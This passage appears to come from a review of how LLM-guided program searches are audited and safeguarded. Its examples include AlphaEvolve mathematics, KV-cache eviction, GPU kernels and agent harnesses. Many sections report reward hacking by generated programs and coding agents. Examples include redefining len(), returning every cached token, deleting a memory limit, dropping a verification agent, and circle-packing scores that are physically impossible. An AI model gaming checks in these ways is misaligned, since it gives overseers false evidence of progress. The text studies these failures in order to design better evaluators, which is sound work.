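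### Nine kinds of edit

An audit can also follow how a program changed during the search. Pelleriti and colleagues saved the programs, prompts and scores from their 121 runs in a data set called EvoTrace, and built EvoReplay, software that can re-run individual steps. The runs used four search systems (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve) and five language models, with 100 rounds per run. Ten of the tasks were C++ contest problems, and six were mathematical problems in Python, such as packing circles.

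The researchers read a sample of edits and sorted them into nine types. A language model then labelled all 10,479 edits in the collection.

| Edit type | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning | Only numbers or settings | A different cooling rate in a random search |
| Local refinement | Part of an existing routine | A bonus for positions near the boundary |
| Architectural change | The method in a core part of the program | A formula replaces a scan over many graph sizes |
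| Composition | A new part joins the existing ones | An extra way to alter a plan by swapping items |
| Efficiency | The cost of getting the same result | A partial sort replaces a full one |
| Bug fix | A defect | A check for a subroutine that has failed |
| Pruning | The program loses a part | The last phase of an optimisation disappears |
| Refactor | The layout of the code | A definition moves to an earlier line |
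| External dependency | The libraries the program uses | A new numerical optimisation library |

Tuning was the most common label, but other kinds of edit were more likely to raise the score. Pelleriti and colleagues compared them using odds ratios. Architectural changes had 1.55 times the odds of an improvement, efficiency edits 1.61 times and external dependencies 3.58 times. These types accounted for about 10%, 4% and 1% of edits, respectively. The highest ratio is the least certain, because external dependency was the one label on which the language model and a human checker agreed poorly. They agreed exactly on the full set of labels for 74.5% of 200 sampled edits.

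A label doesn't always explain why the score rose. In one published example, an edit labelled as a refactor raised a contest score by 9,248 points by moving a definition above the code that used it. Rearranging a working program shouldn't affect its score, so the earlier version probably did not compile. The efficiency example in the table gained about 9.2 × 10^18 points, almost exactly the largest number that a signed 64-bit integer can hold. The evaluator was probably using that number to mark a failed run. In both cases, most of the gain likely came from fixing a broken parent program rather than improving on the best working one.

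A change in the total score can also hide gains and losses on individual tasks. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) examines edits by DGM, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Out of 58 tasks, a typical edit let the agent solve about seven it had previously failed but made it fail about six it had previously solved. The net gain of one task is 1.7 percentage points, which is smaller than the estimated noise between evaluations (a standard deviation of 3.3 points). Gallego's attack on repeated scoring relies on edits of this kind.

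### Contest programs on private tests

The reversal between OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on one contest problem is one result from a larger re-scoring by Pelleriti and colleagues. For 30 runs, they used the contests' private tests to compare the starting program with the final winner on the public tests. Nine runs improved on both the public and private tests, nine gained on the public tests but lost private rating points, and 12 did not change on the private tests.

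Three of the nine losses were between 489 and 1,995 points, and the other six were between 1 and 69. Chance could easily account for the smallest ones. The problem also seems to matter, since three of the four systems lost private points on the same one.

### Replaying the breakthroughs

Pelleriti and colleagues also tested whether a search would repeat its progress from the same point. They took 36 events they describe as new best scores and sent each original prompt to a language model ten more times. The resulting programs nearly always ran but were almost never identical to the original. Their median score was 0.76 times the original program's score.

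The researchers conclude that the gain is broadly reproducible even though the program is not. However, the ratio doesn't measure the gain, because it leaves out the parent's score. If a parent scored 0.90 and the breakthrough scored 1.00, a replay scoring 0.76 would be worse than the parent and reproduce none of the improvement. The original's score is also subject to selection bias, so a replay is likely to score lower.

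Ablation would test more directly which part of a program produced a gain. EvoReplay supports this, but Pelleriti and colleagues report no ablation results.

### New algorithms, tuned constants and returning lines

Pelleriti and colleagues do not report how much of the total improvement came from new algorithms, from tuning or from lines the search had deleted earlier. They say most gains come from a few types of edit, but their odds ratios measure how often an edit helped, not how much it added. About two-thirds of edits have more than one label, so the labels alone can't separate the effect of a new method from that of new constants.

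Their best evidence on tuning comes from 36 programs taken from the middle of runs. A language model picked out up to eight adjustable constants in each program. An optimiser then tried 24 settings for them, using earlier results to choose later settings, while the rest of the program stayed the same. Tuning improved 22 programs, left eight unchanged and made six worse.

For 15 of the programs, the researchers also compared the tuned version with the best program from the whole run. The tuned version matched or beat it in 13 cases. The largest difference was on the problem of placing points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The original search reached 0.521 after 100 rounds, while tuning one of its intermediate programs reached 0.886.

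Much of the late progress in these mathematical runs could therefore have come from tuning alone. This doesn't mean tuning could have replaced the whole search, because each intermediate program already contained any new methods the search had found by then. The adjustable constants could include the number of iterations or restarts, so some tuned programs may have done better simply by running longer. Since many of the programs use random search, 24 runs also give more chances for a lucky result than one run does. Running the untuned program 24 times would show how much of the gain came from extra attempts.

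Pelleriti and colleagues measured the share of newly added lines that matched a line an earlier edit in the same lineage had deleted. The median across runs was about 30%. In one run, the cooling rate changed from 0.99992 to 0.99988, returned to 0.99992 within five rounds, then changed and returned once more. In other cases the returning code may include useful parts, so the figure doesn't measure how much work was wasted or how much of the improvement came from returning lines.

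The paper also defines the 30% in two ways. In the main text, the figure includes only lines identical to deleted ones, but in the appendix it also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, comments or spacing. The share grew during the search in 118 of the 121 runs. Some growth is expected, because deleted lines accumulate and a common line such as a closing bracket can match one by chance.

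## Case reports of faulty evaluators in mathematics and engineering

A case report describes a fault that researchers found during their own search. It can establish that a kind of failure happens and explain how it works. Unlike an audit, which counts the failures in a known set of programs, it can't give a failure rate, because researchers write up the faults they notice and find instructive, and the number of other faults is unknown.

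### When the score is the result

In many mathematical searches the goal is an object, and the program is only a means of producing it. One of AlphaEvolve's problems is to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. A solution gives two coordinates and a radius for each circle, or 78 numbers in all. AlphaEvolve raised the best known sum from 2.634 to 2.63586, and anyone with the 78 numbers can check them.

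Held-out data would add nothing to this result, because the packing is not a sample from a wider population of problems. A program that only prints 78 memorised numbers therefore solves the task completely. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) presents HorizonMath, a benchmark of similar problems, where a good answer is hard to find but a deterministic program can check it.

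A claim about the program itself, such as that it is a good way to pack circles, has to be tested on numbers of circles that the search never scored. Georgiev and colleagues' work on Nikodym sets shows why. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite geometry such that every point of the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. They used AlphaEvolve to search for small Nikodym sets, gave it hints from a paper with a complicated construction, and scored each program by the size of its sets over a range of prime numbers. After a few hundred rounds the program slightly beat the paper's construction, but it did so through tricks that happen to work for small primes. Each smaller set is a valid result for its own prime, but the tricks are not evidence that the program would also beat the construction for large primes.

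To find small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, the same researchers scored each program by its average result on many large primes. When a program did well, they used Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, to derive a general formula for the size of the program's sets, and compared the formula with the sizes they had recorded. In three dimensions, one construction needs at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 13, that is 697 of the 2,197 points in the space. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system, turned the simplest argument into a formal proof. In four dimensions, there was no exact formula to compare with the recorded sizes, and the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked the proof by hand.

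Bérczi makes the same distinction in a second AlphaEvolve paper, *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026). The search produces explicit constructions that a program can check, but the mathematician still has to turn a pattern on a finite test set into a general statement.

### Checks that are looser than the mathematics

Code that checks a mathematical condition can be less strict than the condition itself. Gideoni and colleagues reprint the function that checks circle packings in AlphaEvolve's validation script. It rejects a packing only if the centres of two circles are closer together than the sum of their radii, or if a circle crosses an edge of the square.

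That leaves at least two gaps in the function itself. In Python, every ordering comparison with NaN, the value for an undefined number, is false, so a circle with an undefined centre and a radius of 1,000 would pass both tests. The function also doesn't count the circles, and adding a tiny 27th circle in a gap always raises the total. The code around the function may well catch both problems, and Gideoni and colleagues report no program that exploited either. Still, a check written as a list of reasons to reject will accept any case its author didn't think of, and a search that makes thousands of attempts may find one.

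In experiments by Georgiev and colleagues, candidates exploited loose checks, such as testing positivity only at isolated points. As a constructed example, suppose a function must be positive between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at every multiple of 1/1,000. The function cos(2000πx) equals 1 at each of those points but is negative on half of the interval. A finer grid would catch this function but miss a similar one that oscillates faster.

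A better remedy is to restrict the search to objects that a finite check can fully verify. One of the problems asks for a non-negative function whose autocorrelation (roughly, its overlap with a shifted mirror image of itself) has as low a peak as possible for a given area. Any valid function proves an upper bound on a certain constant. AlphaEvolve searched over step functions, which are flat on each of many equal intervals. Checking the height of every step shows whether the function is negative anywhere. The autocorrelation of a step function is made of straight segments that meet at grid points, so its peak must lie at one of those points. These checks therefore leave no gaps between the points that the search could exploit. AlphaEvolve lowered the bound from about 1.510 to 1.505.

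Georgiev and colleagues also report that relying on answers from cheap language models was a weakness, because the answers were unreliable and candidates exploited this. They found that the search sometimes drifted towards trivial solutions that scored well, so the evaluator had to exclude them.

### Changing the problem instead of the search

An evaluator can be correct and still hold a search back, because it decides which objects the search may consider. Gideoni and colleagues tested how much this matters on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. They gave three methods $20 each per problem:

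- ShinkaEvolve, which uses scores to choose parents, ran for 500 to 800 generations.
- Random sampling repeated one prompt and kept the best program.
- Sequential sampling wrote programs in batches of 20. Each new prompt included three programs from the previous batch with their scores, picked at random from those that ran.

Neither sampling method gives extra weight to high-scoring parents. Sequential sampling still matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and random sampling did so on four. The table gives five of the results. AlphaEvolve's figures come from its own paper and were obtained with an unknown and probably much larger budget.

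| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
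| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Each bound is valid even if the run that found it was lucky. The comparison between search methods is much weaker, because ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem. Comparing methods requires repeated runs even when scores are exact.

The uncertainty inequality stands out because every method reached the same number. The problem concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Each of the two has a smallest distance from zero beyond which it is never negative. The product of these distances can't be arbitrarily small, and the task is to find how small it can be. Any suitable function gives an upper bound. AlphaEvolve's evaluator accepted only functions built from four standard polynomials, which left the search three numbers to choose. Under this restriction, AlphaEvolve had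 improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521.

Gideoni and colleagues suspected that the formulation, rather than the problem itself, was keeping the bound at 0.3521. They allowed eight polynomials instead of four, and rescaled them because the original versions caused numerical errors at higher orders. All three methods then reached 0.3482 on the same budget. The new formulation thus lowered the bound by 0.0039, roughly 20 times AlphaEvolve's improvement, while switching search methods made no difference under either formulation. The gain came from a wider search space rather than a looser check, since functions of this form meet the problem's conditions by construction.

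The circle packing results support the same conclusion. When the prompt included a helper function that computes the largest possible radii for given centres, the program only had to find the centres' 52 coordinates. Random sampling then found a packing that scored 2.63598 among 1,000 programs, equal to ShinkaEvolve's best. But guidance can also make results worse. ShinkaEvolve's usual starting program arranges the circles in rings, and two of three runs that began from it ended with worse packings than runs that began from a bare program. Adding the usual prompt, which includes hints about good and bad solutions, fixed this.

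Gideoni and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty in finding better bounds is designing a good search space, which people still do. However, they reformulated only one problem, and the kissing number problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one, may be an exception. The low-budget runs on it ended far below AlphaEvolve's 593. The difference in budget could explain the gap, but so could the formulation. AlphaEvolve's developers found that the system did better on kissing numbers when each program had a fixed time to improve an existing arrangement than when the program had to write one down directly.

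### A clock and a weak test suite

In Bérczi's work on ranking functions for blow-ups, an exact score tested a narrower property than intended. A ranking function assigns a list of numbers to each stage of a geometric procedure. Two lists are compared by the first number that differs, like words in a dictionary. The goal was a function whose best value so far improves at least once in every five steps, which would help show that the procedure ends.

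In the first few runs, candidates had used a count of by-products as a clock, so Bérczi limited the input to a fixed list of 26 features of the current stage and had the evaluator call each function twice on the same input to confirm that the answers agree. Calling the function twice detects hidden memory and random choices. It can't detect a clock that is part of the input, because the clock reading is the same in both calls, so the choice of features has to exclude such a clock.

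One of the 26 features, the total of the by-products recorded at the current point, may still be a partial clock. Under the simulator's rules, this total rises by 3 in the standard test cases whenever a step uses the same variable as the previous step, and falls back when the variable changes. In all three published ranking functions, a larger total lowers one of the numbers in the list, so counting steps can still look like progress when the earlier numbers are tied. Bérczi included such features because real resolution methods also track these by-products and the search made little headway without these features, so this isn't necessarily cheating. Rescoring the final functions with the total held fixed would show how much they depend on it.

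The second fault was a weak test suite. GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI language model, found the counterexample to the function that had scored perfectly on 71 cases. In the simulation, the second number in the list fell to 915 and then rose, reaching 999 at one later stage. The third and fourth numbers improved at that stage, but dictionary order compares earlier numbers first, so these improvements no longer counted and the best value did not change for five steps. Starting from the failed function, the search took about four hours to find one that passed the enlarged benchmark.

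An evaluator can also be too strict. Bérczi's earliest version required an improvement at every step. Such proofs work that way in an easier setting, but here the requirement rejected nearly every useful candidate. The simulator is also limited because it keeps the exponents in each equation but discards the coefficients. Even if a function were proven to work for every input to the simulator, it might still fail for the real geometric objects.

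### Eleven mathematicians and a critique agent

The widest collection of such incidents comes from *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a study by the developers of AlphaEvolve's user interface. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians for three months while they ran more than 2,300 experiments on their own research problems. They interviewed the participants, read their messages to the support team and logged every experiment.

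One participant reported that a candidate had "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length". AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluator, but the evaluator presumably called `len()` on the returned object, and a Python class can define what `len()` returns. Copying the output into a plain list before measuring it would prevent this particular exploit.

Participants looked for exploits in the objects the programs had built, in pictures of those objects and in the shape of the score curve. They seldom found exploits by reading code, since the programs were often more than 1,000 lines long. When they found one, they changed the evaluator and started again, usually with short trial runs before a long one.

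Bäuerle and colleagues call reward hacking a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments but give no count. One participant said that when a run seemed to be doing well, it was often cheating. The logs held every evaluator and every tree of candidates, so a count was possible in principle, but someone would have had to judge the winning candidates one by one. A rate per experiment would also be hard to interpret, because participants ran many versions of the same problem and a single loophole could appear in dozens of them.

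The interface included a critique agent, a language model that checks the set-up before a run for known ways to cheat. It drew on a list of common patterns that AlphaEvolve's developers had compiled from experience. The agent caught many of these before the search began, and participants found it useful, but new exploits still commonly appeared during the runs, as one would expect with a list of past incidents. Bäuerle and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence of how effective their support tools are.

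Their records also describe a participant who wanted to cut every edge of a figure with as few hyperplanes (flat slices) as possible. The support team thought that the score gave the search too little information, and the participant asked whether partial scores were possible. The participant thought it natural to give credit for cutting most of the edges, but warned that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". The team then suggested a heavy penalty for missed edges, which would let the search pass through incomplete solutions while still favouring complete ones. Georgiev and colleagues made a similar change in a problem about cylinders that all touch one another. They based the score on the distances between the cylinders and got better results than they would have expected from counting the pairs that touch. In both problems, the graded score is meant to guide the search,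 and only the exact condition can decide whether the final object is a valid solution.

### A cache policy that compressed nothing

In engineering, the program itself is usually the product, so it has to work on inputs the evaluator never tested. Requirements also tend to come in pairs, such as small size and accuracy, and a search will sacrifice whichever one the evaluator doesn't measure.

Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, searched for ways to reduce the memory that language models use. While a model reads a prompt, it stores data called keys and values for every token, and for a long prompt this cache can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction policy is a rule for choosing which tokens to drop from the cache. The goal was to discard a set share of the cache while losing as little accuracy as possible.

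Poudel and colleagues' evaluator measured accuracy on RULER, a set of long-prompt tasks, and relied on each policy to return the right number of tokens. In one run, an edit removed the code that cut the ranked list of tokens to the permitted length, so the policy returned every token. Accuracy was excellent because nothing was missing from the cache, and the evaluator scored the program as a success even though it compressed nothing. Poudel and colleagues traced the score to the missing code and tightened the rules for valid output. A policy that picks tokens one at a time must now return exactly the permitted number, with no repeats. If it doesn't, the evaluator rejects it as invalid instead of giving it a low score.

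The rule for policies that keep or drop whole blocks of tokens is weaker, as described. The returned tokens must be valid and distinct, and their number must be the same for every prompt in a batch, but the block-selection code sets that number. A policy that returned every token would therefore pass, unless something outside the candidate limits the number of blocks. Requiring the total to be within one block of the budget would prevent this. For a prompt of 4,096 tokens at 88% compression, the budget is 491 tokens and a block is 20, so a policy could keep 480 or 500 tokens but not all 4,096.

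The same project had a second fault, which involved no trick. For its first four rounds of development, the search scored policies with only 12% of the cache removed. The fourth policy reached 85.5 points at that setting. When the researchers tested it at other settings, it fell about 20 points behind existing methods with 25% removed and about 40 points behind with 83% removed. They then ran the search with 83% removed and replaced the features that policies could use.

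The starting program for the next round already scored about 91.2, and evolution raised the score to 91.4. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from people changing the features and the test conditions, much as it did with the uncertainty inequality. The final policy beat the other methods tested on RULER when at least 75% of the cache was removed. It did worse on understanding long documents, which the search had not scored.

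### Probes for Gemini

A search can also use a sound evaluator that measures something slightly different from what the team ends up wanting. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks using little compute. It uses probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity while the model processes a prompt. A probe should flag these requests, even when they are buried in long prompts, without flagging ordinary programming questions.

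Researchers used AlphaEvolve to search for new probe designs, starting from a known one. The score used to select designs combined false alarms and missed attacks. Because they ran the search early in the project, this score weighted the two kinds of error differently from the measure they later adopted, so the design that scored best in the search may not be the best by the later measure.

The test data also differed from the training and validation data. Kramár and colleagues list nine kinds of error that a probe should avoid. Their training data cover five and their validation data two, both with short prompts. Four appear only in the test data: false alarms on long prompts, missed attacks in long prompts, known jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) and attacks generated by automated red teaming. The researchers left out long prompts because training on them takes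 more than ten times the computing resources, and a search has to train a probe for every candidate. They also wanted to avoid tuning the probes' decision thresholds to the kind of data used in the test.

To correct for both differences, they scored the finished probes on the test data with the final weights. One of AlphaEvolve's designs did better than the other baselines, with an estimated probability above 95%. If the gain were smaller on the test than in the search, the cause could be overfitting, selection bias, the new weights or the new kinds of prompt. Only a second test with the original weights and short prompts could separate the first two causes from the last two.

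### Secure code and working code

In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) searched for better harnesses for coding agents. A harness is everything around the language model: its instructions, tools, checks and order of work. They wanted agents to write code that does what the user asked and resists attack. For each task, the evaluator runs ordinary functional tests on the code and then tries a known exploit, which the agent never sees.

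Either score can rise at the expense of the other. Yu and colleagues point out that a harness may pass more functional tests by relaxing its own checks, or look more secure by refusing behaviour that the task requires. A program that rejects every input, for example, will block the exploit but be useless. Their search therefore keeps several harnesses, each the best under a different balance of function and security, so that neither score can fall sharply without being noticed.

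An agent can average well on two measures while few of its solutions satisfy both. If 60% of its solutions work and 60% are secure, the share that both work and are secure could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on how much the two groups overlap. These limits are known in probability as the Fréchet bounds. Yu and colleagues therefore report the joint share for every method, but they kept the separate scores for guiding the search because those give the language model feedback on which property failed.

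Each candidate harness has two scores, and they return the candidate whose lower score is highest. They make this choice using only the tasks that guided the search and keep the held-out tasks for the final measurement. Selection can therefore bias the winner's search score but not its held-out score.

The security score tests a program against only one known exploit, so a program with a different vulnerability can get the same score as a secure one. Held-out tasks don't fix this, because an agent could score perfectly on both sets of tasks and still write insecure programs. Finding those vulnerabilities would require trying new attacks on the finished code or having someone read it.

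## Evidence on safeguards and validation design

In most of these case reports, researchers repaired the evaluator after noticing a suspicious result. A safeguard should catch such faults sooner, or catch ones that nobody would notice. Researchers have tested few safeguards in controlled experiments. The evidence for most consists of before-and-after reports or advice from people who run such searches. Each safeguard also has a drawback, usually that it takes computing time or wrongly rejects good programs.

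### Held-out conditions that are hard to guess

Gallego drew six design rules from the audit of GPU kernels. They are mainly a defence against configuration fingerprinting.

1. Check the task description for clues to the held-out configuration. This is the only rule of the six with a controlled test, the small experiment that redacted the descriptions.
2. Assume that a model can guess any value from a short public list. If the parameter is a size, choose one off the usual grid. On the magnetism task, GPT-5.5 wrote special code for grids 256, 1,024 and 2,048 points wide. The held-out grid was 1,536 points wide and matched none of them, and the kernel ran at 0.88 times the seed's speed.
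3. Do not rely on prohibitions in the prompt. The sumcheck description banned fixing configuration values in the code, and Opus 4.7's branch on the number of tables complied with the ban.
4. Scan the code for branches on configuration values, but run it on new cases as well. The scan is almost free, but it can't find a wrong constant or a lookup table that overflows fast memory.
5. Measure performance on the held-out configuration as well as correctness.
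6. Report why each winner failed, and not only how many did, because a bare count includes harmless failures and misses branches for disclosed configurations.

The fifth rule has the clearest numerical support. All nine kernels tuned only for the measured case gave correct output on the held-out case, but eight were slower than the seed. Testing only correctness on held-out cases would have caught two of the 16 failures.

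The scan in the fourth rule can also raise false alarms. On a task that computes a hash function, Opus 4.7 wrote a kernel with separate code for each of the three sizes in the task description and tuned all three equally well. The kernel was 1.06 times as fast as the seed on the held-out case, so its gain transferred. A suspicious branch therefore justifies testing a kernel on other values, but not rejecting it.

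Testing the winner on one held-out configuration after the search takes very little compute. The test can detect a bad winner but doesn't supply a better one. The researcher can then fall back on the seed or search again, but a researcher who tests the winners of several searches on the same held-out configuration is in effect using it as validation data.

Hard-to-guess values also protect only against programs that hard-code particular values, so a good held-out set needs unusual data and workloads as well, such as the uneven buckets in the audit. No experiment has yet compared searches that follow the six rules with searches that don't.

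### Checks on the output

A validity check prevents reward hacking by making a requirement explicit. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran three search systems on ten problems in computer systems, such as job scheduling and network routing. One problem involved language models built from many specialised parts, called experts. A candidate had to decide how many copies of each expert to keep and which processor should hold each copy, so that the work was spread evenly. One candidate scored well by giving 97% of the experts zero weight. The researchers then required at least one copy of every expert.

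This is a before-and-after report, like the repair of the cache policy that returned every token. It is good evidence that the new check closed one loophole, but it does not show how many others remain.

Such checks usually take little compute. Their main drawback is that rejecting a program outright can discard useful code. Cheng and colleagues tried an automatic repair step for failed programs. In transaction scheduling, repairing a candidate with a syntax error raised the final score by a factor of 1.1. In a problem about reordering database tables, repair turned a candidate that had hit the 600-second time limit into one that finished in 2.6 seconds, the best program in that search. They don't report how many other repairs produced no improvement.

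They recommend giving invalid programs a low score instead of zero, so that later candidates can build on them. Poudel and colleagues' evaluator, by contrast, rejects any cache policy that returns the wrong number of tokens. A search can combine these approaches by letting an invalid program serve as a parent but never returning it as its final result.

### Limits on what the search may edit

Some candidates bypass a problem's requirements by changing code that should have stayed fixed. In one problem that Cheng and colleagues studied, a program had to place language models on processors without exceeding their memory. The search could rewrite the whole file, and one candidate deleted the variable that held the memory limit. The program caught the resulting error and kept running, so the limit no longer applied. In another problem, candidates had to find cheap routes for copying data to several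 cloud regions. A full rewrite left some data unsent and appeared to cut costs by 90%.

Cheng and colleagues observed that full rewrites made reward hacking more frequent and harder to spot than small edits did. They give no rates, so this observation rests on their experience.

Their explanation also combines two different protections, small edits and a boundary around the code that the search may change. A small edit can delete a memory limit if the limit lies inside the editable region, so the boundary would have provided most of the protection in this example. The same boundary can apply to full rewrites if the search may replace only one function, as in FunSearch.

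The same paper describes three searches with different boundaries. Each was meant to improve a team of language-model agents that write software. A language model counted the team's failures, and fewer failures meant a higher score.

| What the search could change | Success on a software benchmark |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting program) | 40% |
| The agents' roles and how they communicate | 47% |
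| Verification steps and communication | 53% |
| The number and types of agents | 30% |

The winning program in the last search had no agent to verify the work, so it avoided the score's penalty for verification failures. The drop to 30% is a clear case of the product getting worse as the score improved. But the table reports only one result per search, so it can't separate the effect of the boundaries from chance.

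A tight boundary on edits prevents the search from finding improvements outside it. Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with small edits and switching to full rewrites when the search needs more varied programs. Before switching, they advise removing from the file any code that the search has no reason to change. Neither measure replaces a check on the result. An evaluator that confirmed all the data had arrived would have rejected the false 90% saving, regardless of what the search could edit.

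### A second model as reviewer

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) tested a reviewer inside the search loop. In its system, Vesper, a coding agent writes each candidate and the evaluator scores it. A second agent then reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Programs the reviewer flags can't become parents.

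The task was to pack 26 circles into a unit square. Each search could use up to 40 million tokens, including the reviewer's. The researchers ran every version twice, some with a database that let agents look up earlier attempts. In the runs without a reviewer, they ignored scores above 3 when reporting the best result.

| Model writing the programs | Database | Reviewer | Programs per run | Flagged | Best valid score |
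|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | No | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | No | 742 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | No | 90 | – | 2.63598 |

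Exploits were a problem for the stronger model. Without a reviewer, its highest raw score was above 10 billion, but the total radius of a valid packing can't exceed about 2.88 because the circles' areas add up to at most 1. The smaller model produced no impossible scores. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models need more review, though their evidence for this comes from only two models on one task.

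The table doesn't support their further claim that the reviewer improved the stronger model's results. Ignoring scores above 3 gave an equal or better result in all four comparisons. The reviewer also used up tokens, so the stronger model wrote about a quarter fewer programs. With two runs per version, the small differences in score could easily be due to chance.

Circle packing is an unusually poor test of a reviewer, because simple arithmetic exposes the largest exploits and an exact geometric check can catch the rest. A reviewer should be most useful on tasks where nobody can write such a check, and there its error rate is crucial. Ishibashi and colleagues did not compare the reviewer's verdicts with a careful human reading, so some of the flagged programs may have been legitimate and some exploits may have gone undetected.

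A reviewer that decides which programs become parents removes the exploits it recognises, but the ones it misses can spread. The final program therefore needs a separate review, preferably by a person or a different model whose verdicts played no part in the search.

*EvilGenie*, a benchmark for reward hacking by coding agents, provides more evidence for using reviewers. A model judge detected clear cases well, and held-out tests improved detection only slightly.

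### Exploits and overfitting need different tests

Separating exploits from overfitting resolves most of the apparent conflict between that result and the audits, in which held-out tests exposed bad patches and slow kernels that had scored well.

A held-out test often uses the same evaluator that an exploit takes advantage of, so it may not catch the exploit. The list that redefined its own length and AIRA2's answer lookup could both pass a held-out test, but anyone who read the relevant lines of code would see the problem.

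Overfitting often leaves no such trace. A bin-packing rule whose constants happen to suit 20 training problems, or a cache policy that works well only when it discards 12% of the cache, looks like any other program of its kind. A reader may suspect overfitting or selection bias, but only new data can confirm either.

Hard-coded answers and explicit branches on test values can be caught either by reading the code or by running new test cases. If most of the hacks in a benchmark are of this kind, a good reader will find them first, and held-out tests will catch few others.

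Reading the code addresses faults in the evaluator and held-out data address poor generalization, so the two safeguards are complementary. A held-out test can partly address both problems if someone writes its scoring code separately, because an exploit of the first evaluator is then unlikely to work on the second.

### More varied or harder instances

To reduce overfitting, Cheng and colleagues recommend varied test cases, a separate validation set and a penalty for long programs. As evidence for variety, they cite an experiment on scheduling jobs on cheap cloud machines that can shut down without warning. They say that training on a single pattern of availability led to worse results on new workloads. However, the detailed results compare searches that used 3% of the training data with searches that used all of it. The curves have similar shapes in both cases, and the three scheduling methods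 stay in the same order, so the results only weakly support using varied test cases.

*MOSAIC* (Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri, 2026) generates new problem instances during the search. Its programs are rules for building solutions to problems such as the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities. The system takes two rules and has a language model write a function that creates and modifies instances. It repeatedly keeps the instances on which the first rule beats the second by the widest margin, then does the same with the rules swapped. A decision tree finds which features of an instance, such as how tightly the cities cluster, predict the winning rule.

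The system stores its results in a grid of instance types. Each cell holds up to three instances and the rule that does best on them. New instances expose weaknesses in the existing rules, and the search then writes rules to deal with those weaknesses.

An ablation tested generated instances directly by keeping the original instances fixed instead of generating new ones, and changed nothing else. Across six runs, the average excess over the best known route length rose from 9.57% to 10.24%, so the benefit of generating instances is modest. Gungordu and colleagues report no spread for these averages, so the difference could partly be chance. Removing other parts of the system, such as the operator that adapts a rule to a new region of the grid, worsened results far more.

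The figures describe a group of rules rather than a single program. For each test instance, Gungordu and colleagues took the best result from three rules, from five rules, or from every rule the search had found, and averaged the three figures. Choosing the best of five is fair when the answer is a route, because anyone can run all five rules and keep the shortest route, but it takes five times as much computation as running one. They used held-out validation instances to choose which rules to include, so even a search that generates its own tests uses separate data for the final choice.

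Generating instances also takes a lot of computation. At the published settings, comparing one pair of rules can take about 2,200 runs, and the system compares up to ten pairs per round. It also makes progress harder to measure, because the average cost rises whenever the grid gains a harder type of instance. An instance that separates two rules may also look nothing like the problems a user will face. The test problems here had several layouts, including rings and grids, so the training was not too specialised for these problems.

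*EoH-S* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a varied but fixed training set, which for online bin packing contains 128 problems with 200 to 2,000 items each. The search keeps a set of rules that complement one another and scores the set by its best rule on each problem. On test problems with 10,000 items and large bins, the set used 0.10% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 0.38% more for the ten best rules from FunSearch. Both methods trained on the same 128 problems, so the advantage is evidence for keeping complementary rules rather than for varying the training data.

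The score is also hard to achieve in practice. The items arrive one at a time, so a user can't try ten rules on the same delivery and keep the best packing. The user would have to predict which rule will suit the items, and would match Liu and colleagues' score only if every prediction were right.

### Searching for the evaluator

In *MOSAIC*, the search creates the test problems, but success is always measured by route length. *MEMENTO* goes further and searches for evaluators. This could help where the main difficulty is writing a good evaluator, but it raises the question of how to check the evaluators.

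Cheng and colleagues propose using a tool such as OpenEvolve to revise a simulator until its predictions of speed and delay match measurements from the real system. The measurements would then serve as a check on the simulator, which itself evaluates candidate programs. This is a proposal for future work and has not yet been tested.

A simulator found in this way is a fitted program, so it can overfit. It may match the real system for the schedulers in its training data but be wrong about new ones. A search for better schedulers will then favour those whose speed the simulator overestimates. Suppose 1,000 schedulers are equally fast, and the simulator's errors on them are independent with a standard deviation of 5%. By the selection-bias formula, the selected scheduler will look about 16% faster than it is, and rerunning the simulator will give the same error.

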